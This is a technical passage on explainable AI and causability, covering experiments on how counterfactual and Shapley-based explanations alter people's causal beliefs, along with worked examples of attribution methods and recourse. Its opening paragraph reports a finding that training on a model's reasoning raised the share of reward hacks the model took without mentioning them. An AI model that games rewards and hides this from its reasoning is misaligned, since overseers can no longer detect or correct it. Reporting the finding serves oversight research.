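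Training can also remove causes from the text. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended) that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of reward hacks stayed roughly constant. Readers can't learn about an omitted cause from the text, and a test that asks them to choose among its sentences can't reveal the omission.

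## Experiments on what explanations lead people to believe and do

Simulation tests measure only whether people can predict the model's output, so they can't show whether someone who learns that asthma lowers the pneumonia score then decides that asthmatic patients need less care. To find out what people conclude about the world, researchers have had them read an explanation and then give advice or make decisions. In other experiments, researchers gave people correct causal information and counted how often it led them to the best choice.

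### Advice for Tom

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise Tom, an imaginary friend who wants a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors. Two of them, education and whether the job is in the public or private sector, plausibly affect pay. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse are more likely to result from high pay than to cause it. An office plant or a smart watch probably has little to do with pay. The other two factors were hours of sleep and frequent skiing trips.

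The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. The control group read only that various factors are related to a higher salary. The prediction group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earns less than £30,000 a year. The explanation group also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse.

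Everyone then answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. For the penthouse, the questions were whether they would expect employees who have one to earn a higher salary, and whether they would recommend that Tom rent one in the hope of raising his salary. The first question is about association and the second about the effect of an action, so a sensible person could rate the penthouse high on the first and low on the second.

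The explanation group gave stronger recommendations than either other group. Its expectations did not differ significantly from the prediction group's, so the explanations seem to have changed people's beliefs about what would work but not about which things were correlated. The effect was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation (η² = 0.03), and it was concentrated in the more doubtful factors. The groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they recommended a degree or a change of sector, which people already favoured without any explanation.

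### A warning about correlation

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 new participants and added a warning for half of them. Among those warned, the prediction and explanation groups read that AI systems learn correlations, and that the factors a system uses need not cause higher salaries. The explanation group also read that the explanations describe these correlations. The control group read only that correlation does not imply causation.

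The appendix to Tešić and Hahn's preprint contains the p-values for each pair of groups. Those below 0.05 are in bold.

| Comparison | Expectations | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1* | | |
| Prediction and control | **0.03** | 0.74 |
| Explanation and prediction | 0.36 | **< 0.001** |
| *Experiment 2* | | |
| Prediction and control, no warning | **0.001** | **< 0.001** |
| Explanation and prediction, no warning | 0.31 | **0.02** |
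| Explanation with and without warning | 0.59 | **0.01** |
| Explanation with warning and control without | **0.001** | **< 0.001** |

For the second experiment, the paper's main text gives a p-value of 0.02 when comparing recommendations between the prediction and control groups, but the table gives that value for the explanation and prediction groups.

The warning lowered the explanation group's recommendations to about the level of the prediction group's. In this experiment, however, the prediction group recommended the factors more strongly than the control group, which had heard nothing about an AI system. Merely learning that an AI system used a factor made people more willing to recommend it. The warning did not significantly reduce this effect (p = 0.39), and people who received both the explanations and the warning still recommended the factors more strongly than the control group.

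### How much the salary experiments show

A recommendation is only an indirect measure of causal belief. Participants might have recommended more sleep because it is healthy, or an office plant because it is cheap and might help. Tešić and Hahn tried to limit such reasoning by mentioning the hope of a higher salary in the question, and sometimes by telling participants to assume that Tom had the time and money. They did not ask participants directly whether a plant causes higher pay.

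The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, and all nine pointed towards a higher salary. Participants who read nine encouraging sentences may have become more positive in general, or guessed what the researchers expected. Explanations that pointed the other way for some factors would have helped rule this out. The warning has a similar problem, since participants might have lowered their answers simply because the researchers told them twice to be careful.

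The evidence that expectations stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that recommendations rose. With about 30 people per group, a p-value of 0.36 is compatible with a modest difference. The larger second experiment had a similar result, so a large difference is unlikely. Both experiments used the same scenario and factors, so they don't show whether the effect extends beyond salaries. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as strong on unfamiliar subjects, where people have fewer prior beliefs to weigh against an explanation. They also suggest that explanations combining several factors might affect beliefs less than the simple ones they tested.

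The type of explanation may matter too. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants understood the stated content of feature attributions better than that of counterfactual explanations, but they were also more likely to infer things the attributions did not specify. So attributions might mislead people about the world even more than Tom's counterfactuals did, although Tešić and Hahn did not compare the two.

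Chou and colleagues criticize current counterfactual methods for not being based on causal theory. The salary experiments suggest that people may still draw causal conclusions from the explanations these methods produce.

### Explanations at work

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied attributions in tasks where participants' pay depended on their decisions. Laypeople played an abstract investment game, and property experts estimated listing prices for real German apartments. Participants worked without AI, with an AI system's predictions, or with both predictions and explanations. *Expl(AI)ned*, an earlier working paper from the project, reports that explanations led people to weight the available information more like the AI system did. People also changed their beliefs about which information mattered, but unevenly. The researchers interpret this unevenness as confirmation bias, the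 tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs.

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on what happens when an explanation conflicts with such a belief. In the experiment, 156 counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union judged whether newly unemployed people were at low, medium or high risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. A model gave them a risk rating, which they could keep or change. At three job centres, counsellors saw only the rating and the underlying score. At three others, they also saw six features that had contributed to the prediction, chosen by SHAP, a widely used attribution method. The researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed.

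The model tended to rate college graduates as higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings. Wan and colleagues analysed 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. Counsellors with explanations were less accurate than counsellors without them, by about 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the displayed features and by about 14 points when it was.

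Most of the additional loss came from cases where counsellors overrode the model. Among cases where college education was or would have been displayed, accuracy was about 16 points lower when counsellors without explanations overrode the rating, and 28 points lower when counsellors with explanations did. Counsellors with explanations were also less confident when they overrode a rating in these cases.

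Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation drew counsellors' attention to the disputed feature and away from others that mattered. The researchers did not ask counsellors what they believed about college education, so this is an interpretation. They also assigned whole job centres to the two conditions, and with only six centres, local differences could account for part of the result. The explanation may still have described the model correctly, but it gave no reason why graduates might be at higher risk, and counsellors received no feedback on whether they or the model had been right.

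### Correct causal information and everyday choices

People can also make worse decisions after receiving correct causal information, not only after seeing a misleading correlation. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments in *How causal information affects decisions*. They summarised public guidance on health and money as short texts or small causal graphs, similar to the output of causal discovery algorithms, and asked people to choose the best of several actions. The experiments did not use explanations of an AI system.

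One question was about Jane, a new student who wants to avoid gaining weight. Her options were a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding her friends and watching less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of a healthy weight. Another question was about Bob, who has type 2 diabetes and is meeting friends for hamburgers. The best answer was a chicken salad followed by a bike ride, which affects two causes of high blood sugar.

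| Question and group | No causal information | Text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane's weight, Experiment 1 (1,718 people) | 88.8% | 82.7% | 80.1% |
| Jane's weight, Experiment 3 (567) | 89.1% | 81.3% | 77.4% |
| Bob's dinner, people without diabetes, Experiment 2 (559) | 69.9% | – | 86.6% |
| Bob's dinner, people without diabetes, Experiment 3 (320) | 66.9% | – | 86.6% |
| Bob's dinner, people with type 2 diabetes, Experiment 2 (23) | 61.5% | – | 50.0% |

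Causal information made people less likely to choose the right answer for Jane and more likely to choose it for Bob, unless they had diabetes themselves. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it helps people who are new to a subject and hinders those who already have beliefs about it. In the first part of the table, the share who chose the weekend walk rose from 9.1% to 14.5% with either format. The information listed exercise as a cause of healthy weight, which may have misled people into choosing the walk, even though one short walk a week is far less exercise than the guidance recommends.

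Accuracy among people with diabetes dropped from 61.5% (8 of 13 answers correct) to 50.0% (5 of 10), which could easily be due to chance. The effect of familiarity is also hard to separate from the effect of the particular questions, because each subject had only one question per experiment.

The fourth experiment used new questions to address some of these problems. On a question about reducing the risk in a retirement portfolio, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 58.0% with causal information, and having managed retirement savings made no significant difference. On a new diabetes question, people without diabetes did about equally well with causal information (66.1%) and without it (68.9%), so the benefit seen with Bob did not recur. Only 19 participants had diabetes. All of those who received no causal information answered correctly, compared with 41.7% of those who received it, a statistically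 significant difference.

Participants could evidently read the diagrams. They answered about 80% of questions correctly when the subject was an invented factory, musical robots or aliens who plant thoughts in each other's minds. On the two realistic questions, the same people got 57.5% right with text and 65.2% with diagrams. The realistic questions may have been harder, but a general inability to use causal graphs can't explain why participants did worse on them than people who had no graph.

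Experienced people spent about as long on the questions as others did, so they did not seem to be ignoring the information. They may have struggled to combine it with what they already believed. People's ratings of their own knowledge had no significant relation to their scores on a short knowledge test in finance, and a slightly negative relation in diabetes.

### How much of a causal model people can use

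Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, tested whether the diagrams had contained too much or too little. For questions about body weight, they drew a complex diagram based on a British government map of the causes of obesity, whose full version has over 100 variables. Their simple diagrams showed only the causal paths from the best answer to the outcome. Later experiments covered 12 topics, including saving money, choosing a college and raising donations for a cat's dental surgery. The complex diagrams for these topics had 12 variables and 12 to 16 arrows.

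| Correct answers | None | Complex | Simple | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight (263 people) | 68.3% | 68.1% | 84.1% | – |
| 12 topics (300) | 59.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% | – |
| 12 topics (300) | 65.8% | 65.1% | – | Relevant paths highlighted: 81.1% |
| 12 topics (400) | 54.0% | 58.6% | 74.6% | Simple plus two variables: 63.3% |

Simple diagrams helped even on familiar subjects, but complex ones did not help. Highlighting the relevant paths in a complex diagram also helped, even though it removed no information. This suggests that people mainly struggled to find the part that mattered.

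Adding two variables and two arrows to a simple diagram removed much of its benefit, and people who saw the larger diagram were no longer significantly more accurate than people who had no diagram. The added information was correct and should, if anything, have helped them rule out a wrong answer.

Kleinberg and Marsh chose what to include in the simple diagrams by starting from the correct answer, so people could succeed by looking for the option that matched the diagram. This seriously limits the participants' success as evidence of understanding. A causal graph that an algorithm learns from data is not already trimmed to fit each user's decision, and anyone who trims it must first know which decision is best.

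What a causal diagram includes can strongly affect people's choices. For one question about body weight, a simple diagram showed food advertising affecting diet and diet affecting weight. Without a diagram, 96% of participants recommended eating more vegetables and 1% recommended skipping television commercials. With the diagram, 55% recommended vegetables and 44% recommended skipping commercials. Kleinberg and Marsh did not count either answer as wrong, but they note that the direct cause is more likely to bring about the effect in a simple chain of uncertain causes. The diagram's arrows were correct, but it led many people to choose an action that was probably less effective.

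In a final experiment, 800 people chose how much information they wanted before each question. They asked for the simple diagram 42% of the time and the complex one 14% of the time. They were right on 80.2% of the questions where they chose the simple diagram, 69.7% where they chose the complex one and 64.6% where they chose none. These figures don't isolate the effect of the diagrams, because people who ask for different amounts of information may differ in other ways.

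In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 participants four questions about health and retirement savings, including Jane's problem from the first study, and had them explain their choices. Participants were right 61.6% of the time without causal information, 53.5% with it as text and 50.1% with it as a diagram. Causal information therefore reduced accuracy, as it had in the first study five years earlier.

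The written answers included many considerations that the diagrams did not cover. One participant rejected a blood-pressure drug because "we're overmedicating people". One thought a healthy diet was the hardest thing to keep up, and another thought it was one of the easier options. Some of this reasoning counts as error under an answer key based only on causes, even though advice won't affect Jane's weight if she can't follow it.

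That objection does not explain the drop in accuracy, since people without causal information also thought about feasibility. Those who mentioned it tended to answer correctly more often, which was not true of people given diagrams. People whose beliefs partly matched the text they received tended to do worse, and people who relied only on a diagram tended to do better. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that reconciling two partly different accounts is harder than following either one. They did not test whether participants' earlier beliefs were true, so the study can't show whether the information misled people who had been right or failed to correct people who had been wrong.

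### Stronger beliefs and more accurate ones

Tešić and Hahn measured how strongly people would act on a factor, while Zheng and colleagues measured how often people chose the best action. A small invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose that a degree raises salaries and that expensive clothes and office plants do not. People state how strongly they believe that each factor raises salaries, from 0 to 1, and researchers compare their answers with the truth:

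error = Σ (bᵢ − tᵢ)² / n

Here bᵢ is the belief about factor i, tᵢ is 1 if the factor is a real cause and 0 if it is not, and n is the number of factors.

| Invented figures | Truth | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Expensive clothes | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Office plant | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| *Mean belief* | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
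| *Error* | 0 | 0.028 | 0.074 | 0.065 |

The explanation strengthens every belief, including the true one, but nearly triples the error. The warning brings the mean belief down to exactly the right level, but the error is still more than twice its initial size because people now also doubt the value of a degree. A general warning that correlation is not causation can make people more cautious, but it doesn't help them tell which factors are causes.

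If an explanation changed a reader's beliefs in the way shown in the explanation column, it would make those beliefs less accurate, but the reader could still rate it highly for causality on the System Causability Scale. To detect this, researchers have to compare users' answers about the world with the correct answers, which may come from randomised trials or other strong evidence about causes. The questions should include factors that predict the outcome without causing it, such as Tom's penthouse. Otherwise, users who believe that everything in the explanation is a cause would get full marks.

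The comparison group should see the same prediction without the explanation, because the prediction alone changed people's recommendations in the second salary experiment. Researchers also need to report results separately for people with and without experience of the subject, since averaging the two groups can hide harm to one if the other benefits.

Users' confidence is not a reliable substitute for such a test. Confidence did move with accuracy in Zheng and colleagues' third experiment. The diagram reduced the share of people who were very confident about Jane's weight from 82.6% to 69.5%, and among people without diabetes, it raised the share who were very confident about Bob's dinner from 41.7% to 68.8%. But across the 12 topics in Kleinberg and Marsh's final experiment, people who felt more confident about making such decisions were slightly less accurate (r = −0.15), and those who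 had asked for no information were the most confident.

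## What feature attributions and counterfactual explanations say about causes

In the salary experiments, people read plain descriptions of how an AI system behaved and drew doubtful conclusions about the world. Small worked examples can settle whether a conclusion follows logically from an explanation, without participants.

### Shapley values

SHAP, the attribution method in the study of employment counsellors, estimates Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised these in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among players who contribute unequally. In an explanation, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are whatever the researcher wants to divide, such as a prediction or a measure of accuracy. If v(S) is the payoff that a set S of inputs achieves without the others, the Shapley value of input i is

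φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S that leaves out i

Here n is the number of inputs and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before input i in a random ordering of all the inputs. The second is what input i adds when it joins S. An input's Shapley value is therefore its average contribution over all possible orders.

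Suppose we want to predict Y from C and G, where Y and C are independent, each has a variance of 1, and G = Y + C. The best predictor is G − C, which equals Y. Let the payoff for a set of inputs be the share of Y's variance explained by the best predictor that uses only those inputs. The payoff is 0 for C alone, 1/2 for G alone, and 1 for both together.

| Order | C adds | G adds |
|---|---|---|
| C, then G | 0 | 1 |
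| G, then C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Average (Shapley value)* | 0.25 | 0.75 |

C gets a quarter of the credit for predicting Y, although it neither affects Y nor correlates with it. It gets this credit because the model can use it to remove the part of G that is unrelated to Y. G gets the rest, but G is an effect of Y, so intervening on G would not change Y either. The two values correctly measure how much each input helps with prediction, but they would mislead anyone who wanted to change Y.

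### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical version of this problem. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose, G, to find out whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), but the patient has eaten a breakfast containing C units of carbohydrate. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, the average breakfast contains 60 units, and

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + random noise with a standard deviation of 10

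If a patient has a reading of 125 after an average breakfast, the probability of diabetes is about 3%, because the meal accounts for much of the reading. If the breakfast was only 20 units, the probability is about 96%. A large breakfast therefore gets a negative Shapley value, and a reader might conclude that it protects against diabetes.

G is a collider, a common effect of two other variables. Independent causes become correlated once we know the value of their common effect, which statisticians call collider bias. More data would not remove this bias, since even a perfect predictor has it. In another of Martin and Haufe's simulations, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes but gets a negative Shapley value, because the predictor also uses two blood-sugar measurements that both body mass index and diabetes affect.

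Scoring each input on its own would avoid the bias but miss joint effects. Whether two fair coins match depends on both of them, though neither one alone helps to predict it. Martin and Haufe instead keep the other inputs and treat them as set from outside:

contribution of i alongside S = E[Y | xᵢ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

E is the expected value. If someone sets the glucose reading by hand, the reading no longer carries information about diabetes or breakfast, so knowing the breakfast adds nothing. In the example with G = Y + C, applying the same idea to explained variance lowers C's credit from 0.25 to 0 and leaves G's at 0.75. The credits no longer add up to the total, which Martin and Haufe accept deliberately.

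Glucose still receives credit even though it is an effect of diabetes. Martin and Haufe intervene on the other inputs but only observe the one they are scoring, since otherwise a symptom could never count as relevant to a diagnosis. They compare their method, cc-Shapley, with do-Shapley, which Yonghan Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022. Do-Shapley also intervenes on the scored input, and it gives both glucose and breakfast a value of zero. A doctor would want the cc-Shapley values when deciding which test to order and the do-Shapley values when looking for ways to prevent diabetes.

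Calculating cc-Shapley values requires knowing the causal graph behind the data and assuming there are no hidden confounders. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs, because each combination of an input and a context requires two fitted models.

### Filling in the missing inputs

A trained model adds a complication, because it needs a value for every input. To find out what a set S of inputs achieves alone, one has to put something in place of the rest. The usual choice is to average over many possible values, either from the whole population (marginal averaging) or only from cases that share the known values (conditional averaging):

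marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model, x_S are the known values and X_rest are the inputs to fill in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by adding their yearly income to their savings, both in thousands of dollars. The average income is 60, and everyone's savings are 10 less than half their income, so average savings are 20 and the average score is 80. An applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 15 scores 65, and the attributions have to account for the 15-point difference from the average.

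Marginal averaging pairs an income of 50 with the average savings of 20, which gives a score of 70. Income gets −10 and savings get −5, as expected from the model's formula. With conditional averaging, an income of 50 implies savings of 15, and vice versa. Either input alone is enough to determine the full shortfall of 15, so each gets −7.5.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for marginal averaging. Its simplest example is a model that returns its first input and ignores its second. The two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, conditional averaging gives each input an attribution of 0.25, although the second cannot affect the output. Marginal averaging gives 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second.

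Their general argument rests on the difference between a person's real income and the number in the program's income field. Changing that number doesn't change the other fields, so they keep their usual distribution. Marginal averaging therefore calculates exactly what would happen under an intervention on the model's inputs, without requiring knowledge of how income affects savings. Janzing and colleagues stress that this result concerns the program, not the world outside it. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, had proposed conditional averaging and used marginal averaging as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right method and that attempts to improve on it make the attributions worse.

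The main objection to marginal averaging is that it feeds the model impossible cases. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of someone under 16 with a driving licence. In the bank example, no customer has an income of 50 and savings of 20. A simple sum still gives a sensible output for such a case, but a more complex model, trained on nothing like it, might produce almost any output. The attribution would then depend on model behaviour that no real applicant will ever encounter.

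Rozenfeld still prefers marginal averaging, and considers impossible cases a practical problem that can be at least partly fixed. The argument against conditional averaging is that, for two inputs, conditional Shapley values are the average of two other attributions, one that assumes the first input affects the second and one that assumes the reverse. If income affects savings and is credited first, the applicant's attributions are −15 for income and 0 for savings. If savings affect income and are credited first, the attributions are 0 for income and −15 for savings. The average is −7.5 for each, so conditional averaging in effect treats the correlation as causation in both directions.

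This makes conditional values unsuitable for showing what a program uses. They do correctly measure how much one learns about the score from an applicant's income, which a researcher studying the bank's customers might want to know. Rozenfeld mentions an earlier proposal to use marginal values when the aim is to be "true to the model" and conditional values when it is to be "true to the data". A user who sees only a bar chart can't tell which kind it shows, so Sarpong and Commey want studies to report which kind they used, along with nine other items.

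### When a model's causes are also causes in the world

Under some conditions, changing a model's input does reveal a cause in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study a simple measure: change one input from 0 to 1, keep the others as they are, and average the change in the prediction over many cases. They prove that the result is non-zero exactly for the outcome's direct causes if all of the following hold:

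- No input is an effect of the outcome.
- The data include every relevant variable.
- The model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.
- The statistical dependences in the data match the causal graph.

The first condition rules out the glucose example. It is often easy to check, since experts usually know what comes before and after the outcome, even if they do not know how the inputs affect one another.

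The second condition is harder to meet, and the pneumonia model does not meet it because it has no input for treatment. In the invented hospital, adding that input would reverse the sign of asthma's effect on the predicted risk.

Cheng and colleagues extend their results to some kinds of hidden cause. If the data contain a direct cause or effect of the hidden variable, that input acts as a stand-in and also gets a non-zero result. Asthma is a stand-in for intensive care because it determines who receives that care. The method would therefore correctly flag asthma as relevant to death, but a doctor would not learn that asthmatic patients need more care. Some inputs also get non-zero results without being causes or stand-ins, and statistical tests can remove only some of these. If a hidden cause has no stand-in, Cheng and colleagues advise against interpreting the results causally.

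### Attributions that use a causal graph

Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values in 2020. These still divide up the model's prediction, but they fill in the missing inputs with the values that would result if someone set the known ones in the world:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Janzing and colleagues also use interventions to justify their averages, but these interventions change only the number in a field. In Heskes and colleagues' version, cutting a person's income also reduces their savings. If income affects savings in the bank example, setting income to 50 lowers savings to 15, but setting savings to 15 leaves income at 60. The attribution for income is then −12.5, which combines its direct effect on the score with part of its effect through savings.

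| How missing inputs are filled in | Income | Savings | Needed besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −10 | −5 | Typical values of the inputs |
| Conditional | −7.5 | −7.5 | How the inputs vary together |
| Causal, income affects savings | −12.5 | −2.5 | The same, and a causal graph |
| Causal, savings affect income | −5 | −10 | The same, and a causal graph |

The last two rows describe the same model, applicant and customer records. They differ only in the direction of one arrow, and that changes which input appears more important.

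Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, say that this method requires the complete graph, while Rozenfeld says that a partly specified structure is enough. In either case, someone has to supply causal knowledge that the model does not contain.

Martin and Haufe applied causal Shapley values to the breakfast example and found that a large breakfast still gets a negative value. They call this false, which is right if the value is read as a claim about diabetes. But the predictor does lower its estimate when someone enters a larger breakfast, so the value correctly describes the model. Causal Shapley values use a causal graph of the inputs, but they still explain the model's prediction rather than the disease.

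Causal SHAP is meant to avoid the need for expert knowledge by estimating the causal graph from data. The PC algorithm infers the graph's arrows, and the IDA algorithm estimates the strength of each effect. The method samples missing inputs according to the graph, multiplies each input's contribution by its share of the estimated effects on the outcome, and rescales the results to add up to the prediction. Ng and colleagues assume that no hidden variables influence the data.

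A test of Causal SHAP used simulated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink coffee, which has no effect on the risk. Kernel SHAP, a standard version of SHAP that treats inputs as independent, gave coffee a score of 1.95, while Causal SHAP gave it 0.

Causal SHAP's score of zero correctly indicates that coffee does not cause cancer, but it may misrepresent how the model works. Kernel SHAP's score suggests that the trained model did respond to the coffee field, probably because coffee carries information about smoking. Causal SHAP gives a score of zero to any input that has no path to the outcome in the estimated graph, even if the model uses that input. An engineer who used it to check whether the model uses coffee could therefore get the wrong answer.

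The evaluation has a similar weakness, because the scores that Ng and colleagues treated as correct came from ordinary SHAP on a smaller set of inputs without coffee, and so describe a different model. Causal SHAP came closest to these scores. The paper labels its errors as root mean squares, but they are sums of squares. This does not affect the ranking.

On two real medical data sets, the researchers added inputs in order of their scores and measured how quickly the predictions became accurate. Causal SHAP reached 0.8594 on a standard accuracy measure for irritable bowel syndrome, compared with 0.8589 for the best alternative, and 0.6271 compared with 0.6263 for colorectal cancer. Results varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these differences are negligible. An input can also do well on this test by predicting the outcome without causing it, as breakfast does, so even a large lead would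 not have shown that the method had found causes.

### Changing a form and changing a life

Counterfactual explanations avoid the problem of missing inputs because they specify a complete alternative input. Suppose the bank lends to applicants who score at least 80. It could tell the applicant with 65 points that they would have got the loan with an income of 65 instead of 50. This is true of the model if the savings field stays at 15, and anyone can check it by running the model again.

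If income affects savings in the way described, a $10,000 raise is enough, because it also adds $5,000 to savings. An applicant who took the explanation as advice to earn another $15,000 would be aiming for more than necessary.

| Thousands of dollars | Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Income field changed to 65 | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Income raised by 10 in the world | 60 | 20 | 80 |
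| Income raised by 15 in the world | 65 | 22.5 | 87.5 |

In this example, the side effect helps the applicant. But if the applicant could earn more only by changing jobs, and the model deducted points for a short time with the current employer, the recommended raise might not be enough.

Computer scientists use "recourse" for actions that would get a person a better decision. As Chou and colleagues describe it, Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues treat these actions as interventions in a causal model of the person's circumstances. They look for the action that takes the person the least effort, rather than the input closest to the original, and let other variables change in response to that action. They assume the causal model is imperfect, because causal models are hard to learn from data.

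Karimi and colleagues propose two ways to deal with this uncertainty. One averages over several plausible versions of the equations. The other estimates the average effect of an action without making assumptions about the equations. On simulated data, both gave more reliable recommendations than methods that ignored the uncertainty.

The bank example shows why the uncertainty matters. If each extra $1,000 of income adds s thousand dollars to savings, the applicant needs a raise of 15/(1 + s) thousand dollars. The raise is $10,000 if s is 0.5 but $12,500 if s is 0.2. A cautious adviser who considered both values possible would recommend the larger raise.

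Recourse changes the decision but may not change the event that the model predicts. An applicant who borrows $15,000 from a relative and deposits it will pass the bank's test without becoming more likely to repay the loan. A patient who skips breakfast before a glucose test may get a better prediction but still have diabetes. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares counterfactuals in causal inference and explainable AI, and finds that the two fields share the core idea but use and interpret it differently.

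### Do counterfactual explanations need a causal theory?

Chou and colleagues argue that most counterfactual explanations cannot provide causability. They hold that a system can do so only if it is based on a formal theory of causes, such as Pearl's. Most algorithms only search for the nearest input that gets a different output. Chou and colleagues classify 25 algorithms and mark only one, by Karimi and colleagues, as causal. They warn that the others could lead people to poor or biased decisions. In their abstract, they write that such algorithms "cannot promote causability", but later in the paper they write only that they might not.

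Their argument is strong for causes in the world. A search for the nearest input that changes the prediction could find the asthma rule, but it would not show that treatment explains the rule.

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, replies that such explanations can identify causes in the model. Under James Woodward's definition, which Baron uses, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while the other variables stay fixed. The income explanation meets this definition because changing the income field, with savings fixed, changes the bank's decision. Running a program on an altered input is an experiment, so no confounder can distort the result. This holds even though the algorithm that chose the alteration did not use a theory of causes.

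A counterfactual explanation that changes several inputs at once may include some that are not causes. For example, an algorithm might report that a higher income and a different phone number would have secured a loan, although the phone number played no part. But if no smaller set of the changes would have been enough, every changed input is a cause. Some algorithms work with a simplified copy of the model, so their results need to be checked on the original.

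Baron distinguishes partial causal understanding, or correctly identifying at least one cause of the output, from full understanding, or identifying all of the causes and nothing else. Standard counterfactual explanations can provide partial understanding but do not reliably provide full understanding. In Baron's example, a bank rejects a loan application from Sara, who earns 60,000 and has savings of 20,000. She learns that 4,000 more in either income or savings would have been enough, and that her age also counted. She can correctly conclude that all three inputs affected the decision, but she can't rule out her suburb or marital status, because the algorithm reports only the smallest changes that would have got the loan approved.

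This matters because people want explanations partly to contest unfair decisions. Baron argues that Sara needs to know all the causes before she can judge whether a challenge is worthwhile. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, a 2021 paper, similarly argues that a satisfactory explanation must include an equation that supports the counterfactual cases. If the rejected applicant knew that "income plus savings must reach 80", they could answer any question about the bank's decisions, whereas one counterfactual case would let them answer only one.

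An auditor can use counterfactual explanations to prove that a model has a fault. If changing only the applicant's gender changes the decision, the model uses gender, and the auditor needs no causal graph to show it. To show that the model doesn't have such a fault, the auditor also has to test the suspect inputs directly across many applicants.

Auditors and applicants also need different settings for a counterfactual algorithm. Chou and colleagues list plausibility among the properties of a good counterfactual, by which they mean that it should never change fixed characteristics such as gender or race. This restriction is sensible for applicants who want advice, since they can't act on "if you were a man". But an algorithm with this restriction will never show an auditor that a different gender or race would have changed the decision, which is the explanation that exposes discrimination.

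Even an audit of every input can miss discrimination that works through variables other than the protected attribute itself. Suppose a bank's model has no field for ethnicity but gives lower scores to certain postcodes, where past housing discrimination concentrated one ethnic group. An auditor can change the postcode and see that the model uses it. To find out how an applicant's ethnicity affected the decision, the auditor also has to know how ethnicity influences where people live, and that information isn't in the model.

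## What can be proved about finding causes in observational data

The auditor could use census records to learn how ethnicity influences where people live. Like the hospital records behind the pneumonia model, these are observational data, meaning that nobody intervened on the variables while recording them. Holzinger and colleagues (2019) ask, as a main question, whether one can deduce properties from observations alone. They take the question from Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf. Causability depends on the answer, because an explanation can teach a doctor the cause of a real event only if someone has found that cause.

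It is provably impossible to determine what an intervention would do from observational data alone. Adding assumptions about causes sometimes makes it possible. Some of these assumptions are general enough to apply to almost any subject, and much of the disagreement is about how often they hold.

### One correlation, many possible causes

Suppose researchers measure two normally distributed variables, X and Y, rescale each to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and find a correlation of 0.8 between them. Any of the four processes below could have produced this correlation. Z is an unmeasured common cause on the same scale, and each noise term is an independent, normally distributed influence that brings the variance of the variable it is added to up to 1.

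| Process | Equations | Mean of Y if someone sets X to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Y = 0.8X + noise | 0.8 |
| Y causes X | X = 0.8Y + noise | 0 |
| Z causes both | X = 0.894Z + noise, Y = 0.894Z + noise | 0 |
| Z causes both, and X lowers Y | X = 0.9Z + noise, Y = Z − 0.1X + noise | −0.1 |

Means, variances and correlations fully describe a joint normal distribution, so no statistical test can tell these processes apart, however large the sample. In every row, people whose X happens to be 1 have an average Y of 0.8. The effect of setting X to 1 differs from row to row, and in the last row it slightly lowers Y despite the strong positive correlation.

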